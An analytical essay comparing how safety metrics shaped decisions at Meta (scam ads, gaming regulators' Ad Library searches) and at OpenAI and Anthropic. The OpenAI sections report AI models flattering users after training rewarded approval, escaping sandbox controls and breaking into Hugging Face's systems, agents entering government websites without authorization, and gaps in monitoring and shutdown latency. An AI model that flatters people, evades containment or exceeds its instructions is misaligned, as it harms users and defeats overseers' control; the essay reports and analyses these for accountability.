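Meta could therefore meet every target and earn as much from prohibited ads in 2027 as in 2024. Growth of 20% is plausible: *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 27% rise in advertising revenue, to $59.36 billion. A target for the number of victims or their losses wouldn't become easier to meet just because Meta sold more ads to honest businesses.

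### Bans, higher prices and user reports

Meta's systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud, and according to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only when the estimate is 95% or higher. A high threshold means fewer honest businesses are banned by mistake. If the estimates are accurate, banning 100 advertisers who score 90% would remove about 90 fraudsters and 10 honest businesses, some of which may depend on Facebook for customers. But Meta could instead have held back those advertisers' ads until they proved who they were.

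Instead, from 2024 Meta charged suspected fraudsters who scored below the threshold more for ads. Advertisers bid against each other for space, and Meta added a penalty to the price these suspects had to pay. If an honest shop bid $10, for example, a suspected fraudster might need to pay $13 to win. If the fraudster won't pay that, users see the shop's ad. Otherwise they see the scam, and Meta earns more from it than it would have without the penalty.

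Stone told Reuters that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue. If that is right, Meta didn't profit from the policy overall. But it still charged its highest prices to the advertisers it suspected most and had not banned.

Meta also gave more chances to advertisers who spent more. A small advertiser could be flagged for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it. Some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes and stayed open.

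Meta prefers to cite the number of complaints as evidence of progress. Stone said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. A fall that large probably reflects some real improvement, but people also stop complaining when nothing happens. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. The staff hoped to reduce that to 75%. Those reports concerned messages rather than ads, so they don't contradict the 58% figure, but Meta's handling of them gives users a reason to doubt that reporting works.

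The number of ads removed is no better a measure, because it rises both when enforcement improves and when there are more scams. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* compared the 134 million pieces of scam ad content that Meta had removed by that point in 2025 with the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024, and inferred that Meta was doing worse. But Google may equally have had more scams to remove. Platformer also points out that no platform publishes the prevalence of scams, which is the figure needed to tell which explanation is right.

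### Revenue as the guardrail

For the first half of 2025, a February document limited what the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could cost the company. The team wasn't to take actions that would lose more than 0.15% of Meta's total revenue:

0.15% × $90 billion = $135 million

The manager in charge urged caution and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Meta's safety team had to show that its work wouldn't do much harm to revenue, just as a Spotify team launching a product has to show that the product won't do much harm to certain other metrics. Revenue lost when the safety team blocked honest ads by mistake also counted towards the limit, so each mistake left less room to act against fraud.

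The $135 million limit on lost revenue was about 4% of the $3.5 billion or so that Meta was earning every six months from the scam ads it thought carried the most legal risk. The team could remove more than 4% of those ads, because when one is removed, another advertiser takes the space. If the replacement pays 80% as much, Meta loses only a fifth of the price, and the team could remove $675 million of ads, which is still only about 19% of the riskiest ones.

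Stone told Reuters that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's own targets give this some support. Going from 10.1% to 7.3% in a year meant replacing or losing ads worth 2.8% of revenue, almost 19 times 0.15%, which a strict limit would have made difficult. But the manager evidently treated the number as a constraint when instructing the team, and a projection can work as a limit if staff expect trouble for exceeding it.

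The documents that Reuters described included no matching rule to stop an advertising product from launching if it increased scams by more than a set percentage.

### The China team

China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people elsewhere. Meta earned $18.4 billion from these ads in 2024, more than a tenth of its revenue. It calculated that about 19% of the money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Roughly a quarter of all such ads on Meta's platforms came from China.

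After staff warned of growing harm in April 2024, Meta set up a team to deal with Chinese advertisers. In the second half of that year, violating ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from China. Then, according to a document from late 2024, the team was "asked to pause" because of an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck." Meta disbanded the team, let new Chinese agencies back onto its platforms, and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By the middle of 2025, violating ads were back up to about 16% of revenue from China.

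If honest Chinese advertising had stayed the same, going from 19% to 9% would have removed about $2 billion a year of ads, not counting any that replaced them. Reuters couldn't establish what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said that the team was always temporary, that Zuckerberg didn't order anyone to disband it, and that the instruction was to redouble efforts against scams everywhere, including China. Lazarus (2025) reports in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* that Stone also said the teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams.

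A temporary team's methods can stay in use after it disbands, and a company that was redoubling its efforts in China would not normally expect the share of violating ads to rise by seven percentage points. The fall and later rise are fairly good evidence that the crackdown had worked. Because Meta ended both the team and the freeze on new agencies, we can't tell how much each contributed.

According to a February 2025 document, Meta would no longer try to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of ads from elsewhere and would only "maintain the % of global harm." Stone said this was part of focusing on the most serious harms worldwide. Meta kept the metric but changed the target to accept the existing level of harm.

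The way Meta sold ads in China made enforcement harder. Eleven large agencies bought most of the ads on behalf of smaller ones. When Meta's systems flagged an ad from one of these agencies, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had produced $28 million of violating ads in a month, more than three quarters of it from accounts with this protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague replied that it wouldn't, because "the revenue impact is too high." After checking that colleagues responsible for growth didn't object, the enforcement staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million a month, a tenth of the total. Stone said those numbers weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

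The growth staff apparently had an informal veto over the safety staff, the reverse of a factory where a safety officer can stop the production line.

Safety metrics did sometimes change Meta's decisions. Advertising from newly admitted Chinese agencies was worth $240 million a year, and in late 2024 Meta found that half of it broke its rules. Staff built a dashboard to track these agencies and met weekly to review it, and Meta again stopped admitting new ones. That decision cost little compared with $18.4 billion, and it affected agencies that Meta didn't yet depend on.

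Rob Leathern, who ran Facebook's business integrity work until 2020, suggested to Lazarus that Meta could use a simple gate, measuring each partner's violation rate and dropping those above a threshold every quarter. In 2025, Meta did begin paying lower commissions to agencies that brought in too many bad ads. The lower commissions were a weight rather than a gate, and the violations that staff found in May came after they had started.

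### Fines and the price of verification

Meta's staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion for scam ads. A November 2024 document said that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from legally risky scam ads, and that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads." At that rate, two months of revenue from those ads would cover a $1 billion fine. According to the same document, leaders had decided to act only when regulators were about to force them to. Stone denied that this was Meta's policy.

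The comparison explains why Meta could give scams the top score in its internal ranking of legal, regulatory and reputational risks in 2025 without acting much faster. Managers knew from the score that the risk was large, but the expected fine was still smaller than the revenue.

Meta also estimated the cost of the most obvious remedy, checking every advertiser's identity. Staff thought Meta could introduce this in any country within six weeks. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of total revenue, because some advertisers would fail or refuse the check. In 2024, 4.8% of revenue was $7.9 billion. Google had already started checking every advertiser in 2020. Meta's policy staff planned to announce universal verification in 2025, but leaders changed their minds, and the documents don't include their reasons. Stone said verification was "not a silver bullet" and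 worked best alongside other tools. Stone also said that by the end of 2025, 70% of Meta's revenue came from advertisers it considered verified.

Taiwan changed the calculation by threatening to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad from an unverified advertiser. Staff worked out that the fines would exceed all of Meta's profits in Taiwan, and Meta hurried to verify advertisers there before the deadline. The total fine rises with the number of scam ads, unlike a single settlement, which costs the same however many more ads run before it arrives.

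Estimates of how well verification worked vary widely. In Meta's tests, it immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it. Taiwan's digital ministry told Reuters that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year, but it was counting a narrower category and had also introduced its own scanning system and a complaints portal. When the new rules blocked an advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's systems showed the advertiser's ads to people in other countries. Staff noted that both the revenue and the harm moved to those countries.

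### What regulators saw in the Ad Library

Since 2018 Meta has run the Ad Library, a database where anyone can search the ads on its platforms. In 2024 Japanese officials were using it to look for scams. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser, and its staff recognised that the officials were treating these searches as a simple test of how well the company was tackling scams.

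Staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for most. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up, both from the library and from the platforms. Eventually they went four days without finding any. A prominent Japanese politician said that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan didn't impose the rule.

Stone told Reuters that this is not misleading, because every ad removed from the library is also removed from Facebook and Instagram, and fewer scams in the library mean fewer on the platforms. The first claim is true, and it matters because the removals made users in Japan safer from those ads. The second depends on whether the ads in the search results resemble the rest. Suppose 10,000 scam ads were running and 300 of them contained the popular search terms. Deleting the 300 would reduce scams by 3%, but an official who searched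 for those terms would find none and might conclude that the problem had gone.

This is the causal form of Goodhart's law in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, with some of the adversarial form. Staff acted directly on the results that officials were using as evidence. They said the purpose was to make bad ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists," and they called what they were managing "prevalence perception." English hospitals did something similar when they brought in extra staff for the period when waiting times counted.

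Meta extended the method to the United States, Europe, India, Australia and other markets, with a list of likely search terms for each country. It also changed the library so that searches showed only active ads by default, which hid scams it had already caught. Managers considered removing keyword search but feared regulators' reaction. Stone said Meta wasn't considering removing it. A regulator could avoid most of this by drawing its own random sample of ads, as Meta does to measure the prevalence of hate speech.

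### Courts and regulators in 2026

The reports first led to political pressure. In February 2026 the Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in Congress, asked Zuckerberg how many people Meta employed to prevent scams, how much it spent, and what share of users' complaints it had answered each year since 2020.

Victims had little success in court. In June and July a federal judge in California dismissed several proposed class actions over fraudulent investment ads, ruling that federal securities law barred the state-law claims. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reported the rulings and put the losses in two of the cases at nearly $30 million. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reported that Meta argued in another case that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users.

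Governments may do better. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam ads in May, and in October Rhode Island became the first state to do so. The state is seeking penalties for each violation and the return of the profits. Its complaint cites the Reuters reporting (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026). Meta called the suit unfounded and said that in the past year it had removed more than 159 million scam ads and expanded advertiser verification. It has also joined 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries in an operation against scam networks in West Africa (Meta, *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown*, 2026).

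Penalties on other subjects became much larger during the year. Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compared $942 million of child-safety judgments in New Mexico with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The judgments amounted to about six days of profit, and in August investors still seemed unconcerned. That month Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by nearly all the states that it had designed its platforms to addict children.

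On October 21 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion, about five months of profit. A jury had found that the company misled people about privacy, hate speech and misinformation. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the judge cited 26 deceptive statements over more than 11 years and found that Facebook had kept making its promises after employees warned that it couldn't keep them. State law allowed $5,000 for each of about 43.9 million violations, or $219.5 billion in total, but the judge reduced the penalty to roughly $570 per violation. Meta had argued that the state never showed that anyone in New Mexico relied on the statements or was harmed by them. The company will probably appeal, which could take three or four years.

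The New Mexico case wasn't about scam ads, but it undermines the assumption that a settlement will always be small. In that case, internal warnings helped to establish that Meta had misled people, and Meta's critics can now cite the 10.1% estimate because it is public. A company might therefore conclude that it is safer not to make such estimates.

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, by failing to protect users from scam ads. The law requires Meta to assess its own risks every year. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta had identified the risk of scam ads and that the risk remained largely unchanged across the first four annual reports. It also criticizes the tools users have for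 reporting scams. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still contest them before any decision.

The Commission suggested advertiser verification, among other remedies. If it confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual revenue. Based on 2024 revenue, the maximum fine would be $9.9 billion. That is more than Meta earned in a year from its riskiest scam ads, and about the same as its staff's highest estimate of the first-year cost of universal verification.

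## OpenAI: usage figures and safety findings in release decisions

Meta's safety staff had detailed figures on scam ads but often couldn't get the company to act on them. At OpenAI in April 2025, by contrast, nearly all the figures on a new version of its chatbot, ChatGPT, were good, and the main warning was that some experienced employees didn't like how it behaved. OpenAI released that version and withdrew it within days. Safety findings had more influence in 2026, when OpenAI delayed a model and twice paused training.

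### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o was the model that ChatGPT users got by default. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a new version went through before release:

- In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions to test its maths, coding, conversation and personality.
- In spot checks, which the company called "vibe checks", experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether it behaved well.
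- Safety evaluations mostly tested whether a malicious user could get harmful help from it. For the most capable models, they also covered cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- In a small A/B test, some users got the new version. OpenAI looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it.

The safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also tested its models for deception and made-up facts, but mostly used those results to track progress. Its written principles for the model discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them, but OpenAI had no launch test for it.

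The April update did well in offline evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and chose to launch it because of the users' response.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

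OpenAI's decision to launch was less reckless than it looks in hindsight. The testers' complaint was vague, and a company that stopped a launch whenever somebody felt uneasy would release very little. But the A/B test was poor evidence against this worry, because people tend to like being flattered. A sycophantic model would do well in such a test, as would a model that was simply better, so the good result didn't show which one OpenAI had.

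OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. The second promise turned an advisory opinion into something close to a veto, but OpenAI didn't say who would hold it. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out that nobody outside the company had verified the changes. It also listed questions OpenAI hadn't answered, including who had authorized the April release and what score a model needed to pass.

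### How training rewarded flattery

The same conflict had already arisen during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer's system scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

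In an invented example, a user asks about a bad business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on expected user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Once user approval makes up more than a third of the score, training rewards flattery, even though the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal by the same margin as before. An executive's bonus can have the same flaw if a high enough financial score offsets a bad safety score.

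OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with users who tire of flattery after a day, but less with those who keep enjoying it for months.

### Return visits and usage goals

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a November 2025 *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April of that year the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Measuring ChatGPT's audience had been controversial inside the company in early 2023, when OpenAI hired a firm to do it. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, recalled colleagues asking why it would matter whether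 people used ChatGPT.

OpenAI built many candidates for the April update and tested a few on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user.

The newspaper's account describes a more specific warning than OpenAI's does. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was left out of the formal test results. In that case, the people deciding on the launch may have received a weaker warning than their colleagues were giving each other.

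The rollback was also less complete than it seemed. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, known as GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. Going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5.

The journalists found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A count like this can't establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis or made one worse. OpenAI's analysis after GPT-5's release found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. At that rate, an A/B test with 10,000 people on the new version would include about seven such users, so even a large increase could have gone unnoticed. In the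 spring of 2025, OpenAI also wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company aimed for "healthy engagement" and watched return visits as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. That is reasonable, since people abandon useless products, but return visits also rise when somebody becomes dependent on a chatbot. OpenAI had some evidence of this danger from its research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, but it does make growth in heavy use a doubtful sign of benefit.

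Outside researchers found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, but some users found it cold. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot, after Altman said the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues."

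The reporting doesn't show that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach the 5% goal. But unlike that goal, OpenAI's promise about sycophancy had no numerical target or deadline.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, despite protests from users who had saved it once before. OpenAI had little to lose by then, because only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used the model every day, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026).

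### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI has separate rules for much larger harms, those that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its published safety framework, links a model's tested capabilities to required safeguards. OpenAI tests for three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each, simplified here.

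| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Lets experts develop highly dangerous new threats, or does the whole job without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
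| AI self-improvement | Helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

If a model reaches High, OpenAI must secure it during development, and for the biological and cyber categories it must also have safeguards against misuse before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. The 2025 rules committed OpenAI to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards.

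The decision starts with automated tests. OpenAI sets in advance the score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper tests. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

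The framework can therefore block a release, but the people who can override it also run the business. Under Google's error budget rules, each override counts as a failure that needs investigating. OpenAI has no equivalent rule for its leaders, although it documents the advisory group's reasoning and lets employees ask for a summary.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The clause lets a rival's behaviour change what OpenAI has to do, but it makes some sense, because one company's caution achieves less when the same capability is available elsewhere.

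The capability tests are unusual among safety metrics because a high score can mean that a model is both more dangerous and easier to sell. A model that is better at finding security flaws, for example, is also more useful to a company that wants its own flaws found. Unlike a factory reducing its injury rate, OpenAI can't lower a high score without giving up some of what it sells. Otherwise, it can only add safeguards or decide that the score doesn't count. It always has some room to discount a score because the advisory group bases its finding on other evidence as well as the scores.

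OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, though it was published on April 15, 2025, ten days before the rollout finished. In the revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. A model that flatters hundreds of millions of people may hurt many of them, but the harm happens one person at a time and is hard to attribute.

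### The August pause

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company's safeguards failed in the summer of 2026 in ways that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Some employees were using a model trained to work on long tasks, and its persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to build new evaluations.

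A more serious incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during an internal cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face's, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

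On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this incident and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. SmarterX, which reports on AI for businesses, adds that the largest planned training run for OpenAI's most advanced model stayed on hold while the company ran smaller ones.

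OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The monitoring was to use about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. That is a substantial continuing cost for a company short of computing power, and OpenAI said it wouldn't pass it directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

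A capability finding and an incident led OpenAI to delay work it wanted to do, which is much better evidence of influence than the 2025 promises. But the company chose the length of the pause and decided what had to change, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor its rival Anthropic was stopping. Altman had said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they pursued things their developers didn't intend.

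The Critical threshold delayed Astra but did not stop it. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the threshold and set out stronger safeguards for it. By September 10, the company was presenting a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on GPT-6 Astra.

That is consistent with a rule that makes release depend on safeguards, but the order of events is less reassuring. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, yet Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it was still rewriting the document in mid-August. OpenAI seems to have decided what Critical safeguards should look like while a nearly finished product was waiting for them, which makes a demanding standard much harder to write because people know which launch it will delay.

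### The September pause and the delayed model

On September 20, OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It resumed on October 1.

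The September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced stronger security for its research systems. Either the August measures weren't all in place or they didn't cover this route to the internet. Either way, the company had resumed at least some training before it could reliably contain its models. The condition for ending the September pause was also hard for outsiders to check because it depended on OpenAI's own confidence.

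During the pause, OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It was more persistent than earlier models, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

The delay is the closest thing to a test of what OpenAI promised after GPT-4o. Persistence helps an AI agent finish a job without supervision, which customers value, but it also makes the agent more likely to work around a restriction. The commercial and safety goals conflicted, and this time the company waited. It also had other reasons to look careful. It announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while the industry was under pressure over misuse of its models. OpenAI hasn't said what the delay cost or what result would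 have been good enough.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

On the day OpenAI announced the delay, it also moved to put the burden of proof on developers. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, which operators of aircraft and nuclear plants already use.

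A safety case requires training to stop unless somebody can explain why it is safe to continue, whereas an ordinary test stops training only if somebody finds a problem. The difference matters most for failures that no test yet covers, such as those OpenAI found in July. With a safety case, a reviewer can ask what would happen if the model reached the internet, even though no model has done so before. In September OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration, because AI models keep gaining new abilities, which makes a safety case harder to write for them than for an aircraft.

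By November the company had made them part of its procedures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, with a review between stages. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the barriers. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically. A central control can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

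The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order. If monitoring takes 20 minutes to raise an alert and an employee takes 10 minutes to understand it, a model has more than half an hour to act. The automatic stop avoids that wait, but only for the kind of event it detects.

The reviews resemble the FAA's limit on Boeing's production in that both require approval before a project can expand. But Boeing has to persuade a regulator, whereas OpenAI writes the safety case for a model it wants to release and decides whether to accept it.

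### The postponed share offering

A company preparing to go public has a strong reason to keep growing and avoid bad news. OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026. In September, Altman told Fortune that the offering wouldn't happen that year and that, "given everything happening with safety," it would be an ill-advised time to go public.

Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, treats safety as one reason OpenAI delayed its IPO. Its influence is hard to separate from commercial caution, which could have led to the same decision on its own. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose 20% between June and July, so it may not have needed the money urgently. Investors might also have paid less for shares in a company whose models had just broken into another firm's computers.

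The postponement may still make it easier to act on safety findings. OpenAI announced the September pause in training less than two weeks after Altman's interview. If the company had been selling shares then, each week of the pause could have lowered the share price, and executives would have had a personal interest in ending it early.

### A disputed reorganization and outside assessors

While adding these rules, OpenAI also changed who did the safety work. In August the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

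OpenAI said that separate research leaders handled cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, and that all of them reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* had described the same kind of division, with senior staff in existing teams taking over each subject. Nobody seems to have lost a job, and the newspaper didn't withdraw its story. OpenAI and the newspaper disagree about whether a Preparedness team still exists when its work is organized this way.

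Under the new arrangement, a biologist who works beside the people building a model may learn about a problem sooner than someone on a separate team would. But the Hugging Face incident combined skill at hacking with a willingness to ignore limits, and a group that studies only one subject may miss a danger that involves two. It may also find it harder to oppose a launch that the rest of its team is working towards. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for splitting jobs applies here too.

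In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four independent groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which could clarify what staff may tell outsiders. If the assessors can publish results that the company dislikes, safety findings could also reach the public without going through OpenAI's management.

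### A shared limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has said that its pauses hurt its competitive position. A developer that stops alone may fall behind rivals who keep going, which weakens any rule that a company enforces on itself. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. The limits would change as confidence in safety improved.

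They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage in small units, usually words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next unit. The measure uses the probabilities it gave to the units that actually came next:

perplexity = (1 ÷ product of those probabilities)^(1 ÷ number of units)

If a model gives probabilities of ½, ¼, ½ and ¼ to four units, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among about 2.8 equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity that a model mustn't fall below without further safeguards.

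Perplexity has some advantages as a shared measure. Different developers can calculate it on the same text, and it changes gradually as models improve, whereas a test of specific problems is of little use once every model can solve them all. OpenAI published how its own scores had changed and proposed using perplexity alongside other tests, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

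But a developer could also manipulate the number by changing the units. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. One splits the passage into 100 units and has a perplexity of 2, while the other splits it into 50 longer units and has a perplexity of 4, which makes it appear further from the limit. Everyone could prevent this by agreeing to measure prediction per character, but a developer might then train a model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its other abilities alone.

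A harder problem to fix is that perplexity may not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for completing tasks, so it can make the model much better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone would therefore give developers a reason to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, just as a worker paid for output neglects unpaid safety work. Yet reinforcement learning is the stage of training that worried OpenAI most, the one it paused in August and for which it wanted safety documentation.

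OpenAI's plan to use other tests as well could reduce this problem, but those tests would have to capture what reinforcement learning adds. They would also bring back the judgments about evidence that a single number was meant to reduce. OpenAI wants the first safety check to be about how well people can monitor a model, but its proposal does not specify the level at which the check would apply or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

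## Anthropic: who can change a safety commitment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, judges for itself whether they are safe enough to release, as OpenAI does with its own models. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models whenever the models' abilities outpaced its safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and sold shares to the public nine months later.

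Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is a more reliable guide to who controls the company than its publicity, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set a price range of $70 to $78 on November 17 and did not change the main governance terms. The final price of $83 valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The offering closed on November 20, after investors had bought 1.127 billion shares for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

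### What investors learned about safety

On its website for the offering, Anthropic highlighted third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. It also highlighted a more than fourfold gain in computing efficiency and more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year. Investors can't tell from these commercial metrics whether Claude has become safer.

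A safety target in an executive's bonus would make little difference at Anthropic, because the founders' shares are worth far more than the bonus. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. The remaining 48 million are worth about $4 billion at the offering price. A 1% change in the share price is therefore worth about $40 million to a founder, compared with $400,000 for the ESG goals in Badawi and Bartlett's example.

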